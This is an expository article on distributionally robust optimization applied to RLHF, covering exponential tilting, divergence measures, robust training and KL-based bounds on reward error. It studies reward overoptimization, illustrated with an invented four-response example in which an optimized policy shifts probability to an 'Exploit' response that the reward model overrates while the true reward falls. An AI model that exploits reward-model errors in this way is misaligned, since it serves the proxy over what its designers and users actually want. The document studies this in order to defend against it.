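# Distributionally robust optimization and the size of the shift an optimizing policy creates

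## How optimizing a policy changes the data its reward model faces

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of making decisions when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Ordinary stochastic optimization looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under one probability distribution, usually estimated from past data. DRO takes a set of distributions around that estimate and looks for the decision whose worst-case expected loss over the set is lowest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 version of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how much stock to order while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Machine learning researchers now use DRO to train models that should keep working when new data differ from the training data.

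A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are the responses it could write to a prompt. Developers usually cannot write down what makes a response good, so they fit a second model, the reward model, to human judgments, and then adjust the policy until its responses score highly. The reward model was trained on responses the policy wrote before this adjustment. The adjustment itself changes what the policy writes, so the reward model then has to score text unlike the text it was trained on.

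### From preferences to an optimized policy

The best-known procedure of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses that people wrote. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then collect pairs of responses, typically samples from this policy, ask people which response of each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model $\hat r(x,y)$ that gives every prompt $x$ and response $y$ a number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

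$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)]\big)}.$$

A response that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of comparisons. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every response doesn't change the predicted win rates. The score $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and the true reward $u(x,y)$ is what the designers want but cannot observe directly.

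In the third stage a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the policy's expected proxy reward, less a charge for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the penalty for each unit of it. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can pursue reward. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. He also reports that the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard around the release of ChatGPT, learned from about 33,000 prompts, and that the reinforcement learning stage used roughly another 31,000.

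The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With this definition, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

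This formula is the exponential tilt. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response's reward is Δ higher than another's, optimization multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With β = 0.25, a difference of three points multiplies the odds by about 163,000. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

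The tilt also shows how the reward model's errors affect the optimized policy. Let $\delta(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-u(x,y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. Then $\exp(\hat r/\beta)=\exp(u/\beta)\exp(\delta/\beta)$, so the optimized policy is the one that the true reward would have produced, tilted again by the error. Responses that the reward model overrates gain probability and those it underrates lose it, and this effect grows exponentially as β shrinks. The average error over the reference policy's responses is therefore a poor guide to the damage these errors do. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that what matters is the true utility of the response that the optimization selects.

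In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the third stage, takes many limited steps toward it, and a run may stop well short. The formula still shows which policy the objective favors.

### Shifts from outside and shifts from the policy

Most work on distribution shift concerns changes that the model does not cause. A credit model meets a recession, or a diagnostic model moves to a hospital with different scanners. Kuhn and colleagues write the DRO problem as

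$$\min_{a}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}[\ell(a,\xi)],$$

where $a$ is the decision, ξ the uncertain quantities, ℓ the loss and $\mathcal P$ the set of distributions under consideration. The set $\mathcal P$ stays the same whichever decision one picks. A shift of this sort is exogenous.

A decision can also cause a shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictive models that influence what they predict. For example, a bank forecasts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher rate, which makes default more likely. The paper replaces the fixed distribution with a map $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and judges the model by its performative risk, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(\xi;\theta)]$. Because the parameters now affect the distribution as well as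 the loss, the standard theory no longer applies. In a toy example with a biased coin, μ measures how well a feature predicts the toss and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects it. The best parameter is μ when the forecast has no influence on the data and μ/(1 − 2ε) under performative risk. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.20 and 0.25. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example closer to gaming, in which customers strategically change their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works.

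Policy optimization has the same structure, but the developer knows how the distribution changes, whereas the bank does not know its map $D(\theta)$. In RLHF the policy itself is the distribution of responses, so a developer can compute exactly how much more likely any given response has become. The developer does not know the true reward on those responses. In standard DRO, the decision-maker knows the loss function but is uncertain about the distribution. This difference is one reason it is not obvious that DRO's tools carry over to RLHF.

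The shift an optimizing policy creates also differs in direction from a shift such as a recession. A recession has no tendency to move the data toward a credit model's errors, though it may happen to do so. A policy that maximizes $\hat r$ moves toward responses the reward model overrates, because the optimizer receives the same signal from an overrated response as from a good one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases in which selection on a proxy pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The term refers to the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure for control.

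This limits what a held-out test can measure. Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training. If outside conditions change, they can collect a new test set under the new conditions, whether or not anybody trains a policy. But the distribution that an optimized policy creates does not exist until the optimization has run, and comparisons from the reference policy, however many, are not a sample from it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that overoptimization, the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls, is hard to detect without labeled data from the region that the policy is exploring.

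Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data, so the problem shows up as a gap between them. In overoptimization, the policy does improve on the measured objective, but that objective is wrong.

Collecting more data from the reference policy does not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the limit of infinitely many comparisons, where the reward model becomes the best approximation to human preferences that its parameters allow on the reference policy's responses. A different approximation is generally better for a later policy, and the two typically coincide only at the first training step. This argument assumes that no parameter setting reproduces human preferences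 exactly. If one did, and the reference policy gave every response some probability, unlimited data would find it and the shift would do no harm. The assumption seems safe for human preferences over text. Finite data adds another problem, because a response that the reference policy writes once in ten thousand attempts may never reach an annotator.

### Measures of distance

Limiting a shift requires measuring it. Let $Q$ be the reference distribution and $P$ the new one, both over a finite list of responses. The support of a distribution is the set of responses it gives positive probability, which for $Q$ is $\{y: Q(y)>0\}$.

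The KL divergence is the average log ratio of new to old probability, taken under the new distribution, in units that go by the name of nats when the logarithm is natural:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the ratio from one, taken under the old distribution. Squaring makes it react strongly when a rare response becomes common:

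$$\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_y Q(y)\Big(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}-1\Big)^2.$$

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

These are all f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_y Q(y)\,f(P(y)/Q(y))$ for a convex function $f$. KL and chi-squared become infinite if $P$ gives any probability to a response outside the support of $Q$, but total variation stays finite.

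The Wasserstein distance needs an extra ingredient, a cost $d(y,y')$ of moving probability from one response to another. It is the least average cost of turning one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{y,y'}\gamma(y,y')\,d(y,y'),$$

where γ ranges over all the joint distributions with marginals $P$ and $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and a plan for reshaping one into the other. Where f-divergences compare probabilities response by response and ignore whether two responses resemble each other, the Wasserstein distance depends on exactly that.

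An ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen radius $\rho$ of the reference $Q$, $\mathcal P=\{P: D(P,Q)\le\rho\}$, where $D$ is any of these measures. Authors who are less sure of the reward than of the distribution use the same term for a set of reward functions.

### Four kinds of response

In this invented example, a policy can give four kinds of response to a prompt.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
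|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8999 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 3 | −3 |
| Unseen | 0 | 6 | −10 |

The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.0997, and proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.98 under it. If a developer draws pairs of responses from this policy and excludes pairs in which both are of the same kind, the reward model picks the truly better response 99.9% of the time, which would give the developer no reason for concern.

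When we optimize the policy at β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the probability of Good by $e^2\approx7.39$ and that of Exploit by $e^6\approx403$. The unnormalized weights are 0.8999, 0.7389 and 0.0403. Dividing them by their sum, 1.679, gives the second row of the table below. The other rows follow in the same way. Unseen has probability zero in all of them.

| β | Plain | Good | Exploit | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
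|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.8999 | 0.1000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.536 | 0.440 | 0.024 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 91% |
| 1/3 | 0.242 | 0.540 | 0.218 | 2.27 | 1.19 | −0.11 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.241 | 0.719 | 6.47 | 2.40 | −1.92 | 5% |

The last column shows the reward model's accuracy when the developer's test is repeated on pairs of responses from each row's own policy. The reward model is the same in every row, so its accuracy falls from 99.9% to 5% only because the responses change. At β = 0.25, the correlation between proxy and true reward has fallen from 0.98 to −0.96.

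Optimization at first raises the true reward, from 0.10 to a peak of about 0.37 near β = 0.48, because nearly all the probability that leaves Plain goes to Good. Below β of about 0.36, the designers would have done better not to optimize at all. The proxy reward, which a developer can watch during training, rises over the whole range and so gives no sign that the true reward has started to fall. Lambert describes the same rise and fall as a recurring pattern in RLHF runs, though the numbers in this example are not estimates of its size. The harm here comes from the reward error. With the true reward in place of the proxy, β = 0.25 would put 86% of the probability on Good and earn 0.86.

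Unseen has the highest proxy reward but never appears, because the tilt multiplies a probability of zero. Language models give every string a nonzero probability, so this protection is weaker in practice than in the table.

A policy that gives Good a probability of 0.996 and Plain the remaining 0.004 has a KL divergence from the reference of 2.27 nats, the same as the β = 1/3 policy, but its true reward is 0.996 rather than −0.11. Any cap on KL therefore allows both policies or neither. If both are allowed, an optimizer that maximizes the proxy reward will favor the worse one, which has a proxy reward of 1.19 compared with 0.996 for the better one. Chi-squared does distinguish them, at about 9 for the better policy and 477 for the worse, because it grows sharply when a policy makes a one-in-ten-thousand response common. This advantage depends partly on the numbers chosen, which put the error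 on a very rare response. Exploiting an error on a more common response would raise chi-squared less.

Designers who want the better policy have to choose what to limit before they know where the reward model is wrong. They could train against every distribution within some radius of the data, bound how far the policy moves under a chosen measure, plan for the worst reward function that the evidence still allows, or collect new human judgments after each small change to the policy. One objection to all four is that nobody can set these limits correctly without already knowing which responses are bad. It remains unclear what to limit, and whether any limit set without knowing the true reward can exclude Exploit while allowing Good.

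## The case for training against a ball of distributions

Training against a ball of distributions addresses a problem that arises even without a distribution shift. The decision with the lowest loss on a sample looks best partly by chance, so it usually does worse on fresh data from the same source. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) call this the optimizer's curse in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. They argue that planning for a worst case weakens the curse because it acts as a regularizer, which penalizes fitting the quirks of one sample. A policy that maximizes a learned reward also exploits the errors in an estimate, so DRO is an obvious candidate remedy there too.

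Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $z$ a training example and $\ell(\theta,z)$ the loss. The reference $Q$ is usually the empirical distribution, which gives probability $1/N$ to each of the $N$ training examples. With a ball as the ambiguity set, the DRO problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

At $\rho=0$ the ball contains only $Q$, so the problem is ordinary training on average loss. As $\rho$ grows, the problem approaches classical robust optimization, which minimizes the loss under the worst single outcome. Kuhn and colleagues describe that approach as often too conservative for practical use. Intermediate values of $\rho$ give a compromise between the two.

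Earlier versions of DRO, including Scarf's, fixed a few moments of the distribution instead of limiting its distance from a reference distribution. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by moments still includes implausible ones however much data arrives. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, point to Scarf's newsvendor problem, where the worst case puts all demand on two values and the resulting order does poorly under more likely demand distributions. A ball can shrink toward the data as the data accumulate.

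### Reweighting the hard examples

For a KL ball, the inner maximum reduces to a problem in one variable. Take any $\lambda>0$ and any $P$ in the ball. Since $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le\rho$, adding $\lambda(\rho-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q))$ to the expected loss cannot lower it. The identity behind the optimized policy's formula applies here too, with loss in place of reward and λ in place of β:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\lambda\big(\rho-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\big)\;=\;\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_\lambda),$$

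where $P_\lambda(z)$ is proportional to $Q(z)e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}$. Dropping the last term, which is never positive, leaves an upper bound that holds for every λ. The bound is exact when $P=P_\lambda$ and λ is such that $\mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda\|Q)=\rho$. Such a λ exists unless the ball is large enough to hold a distribution concentrated on the highest-loss examples, in which case the worst case is simply the highest loss. Therefore

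$$\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

Hu and Hong showed in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2012) that the min-max problem becomes a single convex minimization in this way. A training algorithm can follow the gradient as usual, except that it weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so the examples the model currently gets most wrong count the most.

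Suppose 90% of the data are common cases and 10% are rare ones, and two classifiers have the losses below. The ball's radius is 0.044 nats.

| Classifier | Loss on common cases | Loss on rare cases | Mean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The worst distribution in this ball doubles the share of rare cases, from 10% to 20%. Ordinary training prefers A and DRO prefers B.

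The distribution $P_\lambda$ is an exponential tilt toward high loss, just as the optimized policy is a tilt toward high proxy reward. If the responses with the highest proxy reward are also the ones the reward model misjudges most, both tilts favor the same responses, and training the reward model against a KL ball covers roughly the shift that the optimized policy creates. This is the best reason to expect distributionally robust optimization, which was developed for other purposes, to help here.

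Other f-divergences penalize extreme reweighting differently. Kuhn and colleagues derive a dual for the whole family, with one extra scalar $\lambda_0$. For the chi-squared divergence, it gives an example with loss $\ell$ a worst-case weight of $\max\{0,\,1+(\ell-\lambda_0)/2\lambda\}$. Weights then grow linearly with loss instead of exponentially, and the examples with the lowest loss may get zero weight.

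### A penalty on variance

When the radius is small, DRO has a simpler interpretation. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, take $n$ examples and consider every reweighting whose chi-squared divergence, halved, is at most $c/n$. Write the weight on example $i$ as $1/n+u_i$. The weights sum to one, so the $u_i$ sum to zero, and the reweighted mean loss exceeds the ordinary mean $\bar\ell$ by $\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$. The ball limits $\sum_i u_i^2$ to $2c/n^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

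$$\max_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2c\,s^2}{n}},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the loss. Equality holds when the extra weight on each example is proportional to its excess loss, provided that this makes no weight negative.

The standard error of the mean loss is $s/\sqrt n$, so the penalty is $\sqrt{2c}$ standard errors. DRO with a small ball therefore picks the model with the lowest upper confidence limit on its loss, rather than the lowest estimated loss. For classifier A, with $s=0.6$, $n=10{,}000$ and $c=3$, the penalty is 0.015, or about two and a half standard errors.

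When the loss is convex, its worst case over a ball is convex too, whereas the loss plus a variance penalty generally is not, which makes it hard to minimize. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that, for bounded losses, the true expected loss of the chosen model is at most the minimized worst-case loss plus $C_2c/n$ with probability at least $1-C_1e^{-c}$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the problem. In one example they construct, the excess loss of the robust estimate falls at the rate $\log n/n$, while that of ordinary training falls at $1/\sqrt n$. They note, however, that in classical problems, where ordinary training is already efficient, the robust estimate has an extra bias of order $\sqrt{c/n}$.

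Kuhn and colleagues extend the variance formula to other smooth f-divergences, where it holds to leading order in the radius. In the KL example above, the formula gives classifier A a worst-case loss of 0.48, while the exact value is 0.50.

### Moving the examples

An f-divergence ball around a sample changes how often each example occurs. A Wasserstein ball changes the examples themselves, at a cost proportional to how far they move. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a plan that moves probability by an average distance of at most $\rho$ raises the expected loss by at most $\rho L$:

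$$\max_{P:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\rho L.$$

Kuhn and colleagues report that the two sides are equal when the loss is convex in the data and the data can take any value in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Minimizing the right-hand side penalizes models that are sensitive to small changes in their input.

For other losses there is a dual. Gao and Kleywegt prove, under mild conditions and for a reference distribution of any kind, that the worst case equals

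$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim Q}\Big[\max_{z}\;\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,\hat z)\Big].$$

Existing work also covers Wasserstein distances of higher order, and Kuhn and colleagues credit several groups, including Blanchet and Murthy, with the extension to continuous data. The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of distance. Each training example moves to the point where the loss minus the penalty for moving there is highest. When a worst-case distribution exists, one such distribution consists of the $N$ training examples in new positions, with at most one of them split in two. Wasserstein DRO is thus related to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs slightly altered to make it fail.

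This protection depends on how fast the loss grows. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which every training point lies at zero and the loss is $z^2$. Moving a probability of $\rho/t$ out to a distance $t$ gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance $\rho$ from the training data, with an expected loss of $\rho t$. Because $t$ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for any positive radius.

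The main argument for accepting this complication is that Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt consider a low-contrast photograph taken by a poor camera and compare histograms of pixel brightness. The KL divergence from the recorded histogram is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for an image too dark to show much detail, so any KL ball that contains the true image also contains the dark one. In Wasserstein distance the true image lies at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0, so a Wasserstein ball can include the true image and exclude the dark one. It is much less clear whether a similar distance exists for text, with good responses near the reference and exploits far from it, because response quality has no natural scale as brightness does.

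### What the radius stands for

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn ask two things of an ambiguity set. It should contain the true distribution with high confidence, and it should be small enough to exclude pathological ones. For data drawn independently from a fixed distribution with light tails, they obtain such a radius from a known bound on how far a sample strays from its source. If η is the acceptable probability of failure and $m$ the dimension of the data, then for large enough $N$ the radius is of order

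$$\rho_N\;\sim\;\left(\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}}.$$

In high dimensions the radius shrinks very slowly as data is added. Halving it takes four times as much data when $m$ is 1, but 1,024 times as much when $m$ is 10. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend against using the formula in practice, because its constants make the ball larger than necessary and it ignores what the particular sample looks like. They advise setting the radius by cross-validation or by bootstrapping, which repeats the procedure on resampled data.

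The slow rate also changes the effect of the radius. Kuhn and colleagues describe a threshold at $N^{-1/2}$. If the radius shrinks faster than this, its effect is lost in sampling noise. If it shrinks at exactly this rate, it acts as a mild regularizer, and if it shrinks more slowly, its effect dominates the noise. With $N=10{,}000$ and $m=10$, the formula gives a radius about 40 times the threshold, ignoring constants.

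In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to the shape of the set. When data has causal or temporal structure, a plain Wasserstein ball around it includes combinations of features that could never occur together, and training against them reduces accuracy. They restrict the set to distributions that keep the structural equations of the data's causal model, and derive a radius that shrinks at a rate independent of the dimension. Their method needs those equations, or good estimates of them.

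A ball can also be statistically useful without containing the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a KL ball around a finite sample never contains a continuous distribution, because every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the sampled points. Yet Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Lam for a close relative of KL. If the radius shrinks like $1/N$, the optimal expected loss lies between the best and worst cases over the ball with any chosen confidence, in the limit of large samples. The radius there reflects uncertainty about the expected loss, a single number that is much easier to estimate than a whole distribution.

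A radius chosen for sampling error is much smaller than the shifts policy optimization typically creates. In the example with $n=10{,}000$ and $c=3$, the radius is 0.0003, and the share of rare cases can rise from 10% to only about 10.7% within the ball. The β = 1/3 policy in the four-response example is 2.27 nats from its reference, more than 7,000 times the radius. The two distances can be compared because KL and half the chi-squared divergence nearly agree for small shifts.

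Someone who expects a real shift needs another way to choose the radius. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) uses a total variation ball for data with outliers and a Wasserstein ball for samples from a shifted population. The radius reflects the outliers' share of the data in the first case and the size of the shift in the second.

A subpopulation shift is the most tractable case because its size depends only on the group's share of the data. If a group makes up a fraction α of the data and the deployed model is used only on that group, the new distribution lies exactly $\log(1/\alpha)$ nats from the old one. A KL ball with a radius of 2.3 nats therefore covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the data, whether or not anybody has identified it. The drawback is that the ball also contains a distribution in which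 a group with 1% of the data makes up 64%.

### What holds inside the ball

Let $\hat\theta$ be the model that DRO selects and $V$ its worst-case loss over the ball. If the target distribution $P^*$ lies in the ball, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\ell(\hat\theta,z)]\;\le\;V\;\le\;\max_{P:\,D(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)]\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

The first inequality holds because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member, and the second holds because $\hat\theta$ minimizes that maximum. If the ball contains $P^*$ with probability $1-\eta$, the bound on the target loss holds with at least that probability.

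This guarantee still holds after optimization has selected $\hat\theta$, when ordinary estimates suffer from the optimizer's curse. It also covers a shift that depends on $\hat\theta$. Suppose a developer trains a reward model against a KL ball around the reference policy and then optimizes a policy against that reward model. The policy depends on the reward model, but if its divergence from the reference policy stays below $\rho$, which the developer can compute, it is still in the ball, and the reward model's average loss on its outputs is at most $V$. Such a ball around a finite sample doesn't fully provide this guarantee because it excludes responses that nobody sampled.

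The bound limits average loss, not the loss on any particular response. If no model in the class does well on every distribution in the ball, $V$ will be high and the guarantee, though true, will be of little use. The bound does not apply to target distributions outside the ball.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the assumptions of DRO with those of conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out scores to build prediction sets with a stated chance of containing the right answer. Conformal prediction needs no ball when the calibration and test data come from the same source. DRO needs a set that contains the true distribution, and its certified radius depends on properties of that unknown distribution, but its guarantee covers every distribution in the set at once. If the test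 distribution differs from the calibration distribution, both methods need an upper limit on the distance between the two distributions, and that limit must come from outside the method.

### Evidence from classification

Duchi and Namkoong compare DRO with ordinary training in three experiments and find that the robust models do better on the harder problems, where the loss varies more. In classification, the robust models gain accuracy on rare classes and lose a little on common ones. The variance formula predicts this, since ordinary training allows a few large losses on rare classes when they come with many small gains elsewhere.

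In 2018, Weihua Hu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason not to expect much more from f-divergence balls. Suppose the loss is one for a misclassified example and zero for a correct one. The worst distribution in the ball can then only move weight from the correct examples to the misclassified ones, and how much it can move at a given radius depends only on the error rate. The worst-case error therefore increases with the ordinary error until it reaches 100%. The classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error at every radius, so DRO returns the ordinary classifier. In practice, training minimizes a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, which gives confident mistakes a higher loss, so DRO and ordinary training can still produce different models. But any advantage of DRO then comes from the choice of loss as much as from the ball.

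Group DRO avoids the problem by restricting the ambiguity set. The developer divides the data into groups in advance, and the set contains every mixture of the groups' distributions $P_1,\dots,P_G$. Expected loss is linear in the mixing proportions, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

Şen and colleagues list Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 work among the methods that optimize the worst case over subpopulations in this way. The table compares two invented classifiers on data with 90% common and 10% rare cases. The KL radius is again 0.044 nats.

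| Classifier | Error on common cases | Error on rare cases | Average error | Worst-case error, KL ball | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 13.9% | 40% |
| D | 6% | 12% | 6.6% | 15.1% | 12% |

Training against the KL ball selects C, as ordinary training does, and group DRO selects D. The improvement comes entirely from the group labels, which show that C's mistakes fall mostly on one group. Someone has to know which groups matter before training starts, which for a reward model would mean knowing which kinds of response a policy will exploit.

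Large neural networks raise a further difficulty because, with enough parameters, they can fit every training example. Every example then has a loss near zero, so the worst-case loss, the variance penalty and the worst-group loss are also near zero, however the examples are weighted. The same problem occurs in a linear model with more parameters than examples, if its parameters start at zero and gradient descent minimizes a weighted squared error. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs, and if these are linearly independent, only one combination fits all the data. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to that combination whatever positive weights the examples carry, so reweighting doesn't change the final parameters. Runtian Zhai and colleagues have studied this failure of reweighting in overparameterized models. Robust training can change the final model only if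 something, such as a penalty on large parameters or early stopping, keeps it from fitting every example.

Recent work has concentrated on making the ambiguity set smaller. Şen and colleagues consider a decision-maker with several imperfect data sources, such as a hospital with few records of its own and many from a larger institution. They build a ball around each source and prepare only for distributions that lie in all of the balls. Exact methods quickly become impractical because the problem grows with the product of the sample sizes, so three sources with 1,000 examples each produce a billion combinations. Their approximation grows only with the total number of examples. When a classifier had to learn from noisy moments and histograms, the approximation roughly halved the gap between models trained against a single ball and the best achievable result. The gain came from extra evidence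 about a distribution that already existed and had been partly observed by several sources.

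## The case for bounding the policy's distance from a reference

A developer who trains against a ball of distributions has to guess how far the data will move. When the policy causes the shift, the developer can instead choose the radius by limiting how far the policy may move during training. The developer still has to turn that limit on distance from the reference policy into a limit on the reward model's average error. Proposals for doing so measure distance by KL divergence, chi-squared divergence, or the largest factor by which any response's probability may grow, and each requires knowing a different fact about the reference policy's responses.

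### A price on KL divergence

As before, let $\delta=\hat r-u$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. The identity that gave the worst case over a KL ball also holds with δ in place of the loss. For any $t>0$ and any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]\;\le\;t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+t\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\delta/t}\big].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Setting $t=\beta$ and subtracting both sides from the proxy reward gives a floor under the true reward:

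$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big].$$

The first two terms on the right are the usual RLHF objective, and the third does not depend on the policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore raises a lower bound on the true reward, whatever the reward model's errors are. This justifies the penalty better than the vague idea that a policy should stay close to its starting point.

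The size of the third term decides whether the floor is useful. If the error under the reference policy is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the best choice of $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]\;\le\;s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and a KL divergence of 8 nats, the reward model overrates the policy's responses by at most two points on average.

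The bound requires $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\delta/t}]$ to be finite for at least one $t$, so the probability of a large overestimate must fall at least exponentially with its size. With a heavier tail, the right-hand side is infinite for every $t$, and even a small KL divergence guarantees nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the harm from optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of its discrepancy from the goal.

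When the errors have an upper limit, the moment is always finite but may still be large. In the four-response example, only Exploit is overrated, by six points. At β = 0.5 the third term is 1.42, so the floor is −1.17, although the policy's true reward is 0.37. The highest floor is 0.13, at β of about 1.25, where the true reward is 0.20. That floor guarantees a small improvement on the reference policy's 0.10.

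A developer would also struggle to measure the moment, because rare, large errors dominate it. A sample of 1,000 reference responses has a 90% chance of containing no Exploit. An estimate from a sample with no Exploit would put the error at zero everywhere and remove the third term.

### A penalty or a hard limit

Instead of charging for KL divergence, a developer can forbid more than ρ nats of it:

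$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\rho.$$

On a single prompt the solution is again an exponential tilt, with β chosen so that the divergence equals ρ. The two methods therefore produce the same family of policies, but the developer fixes β in one and ρ in the other.

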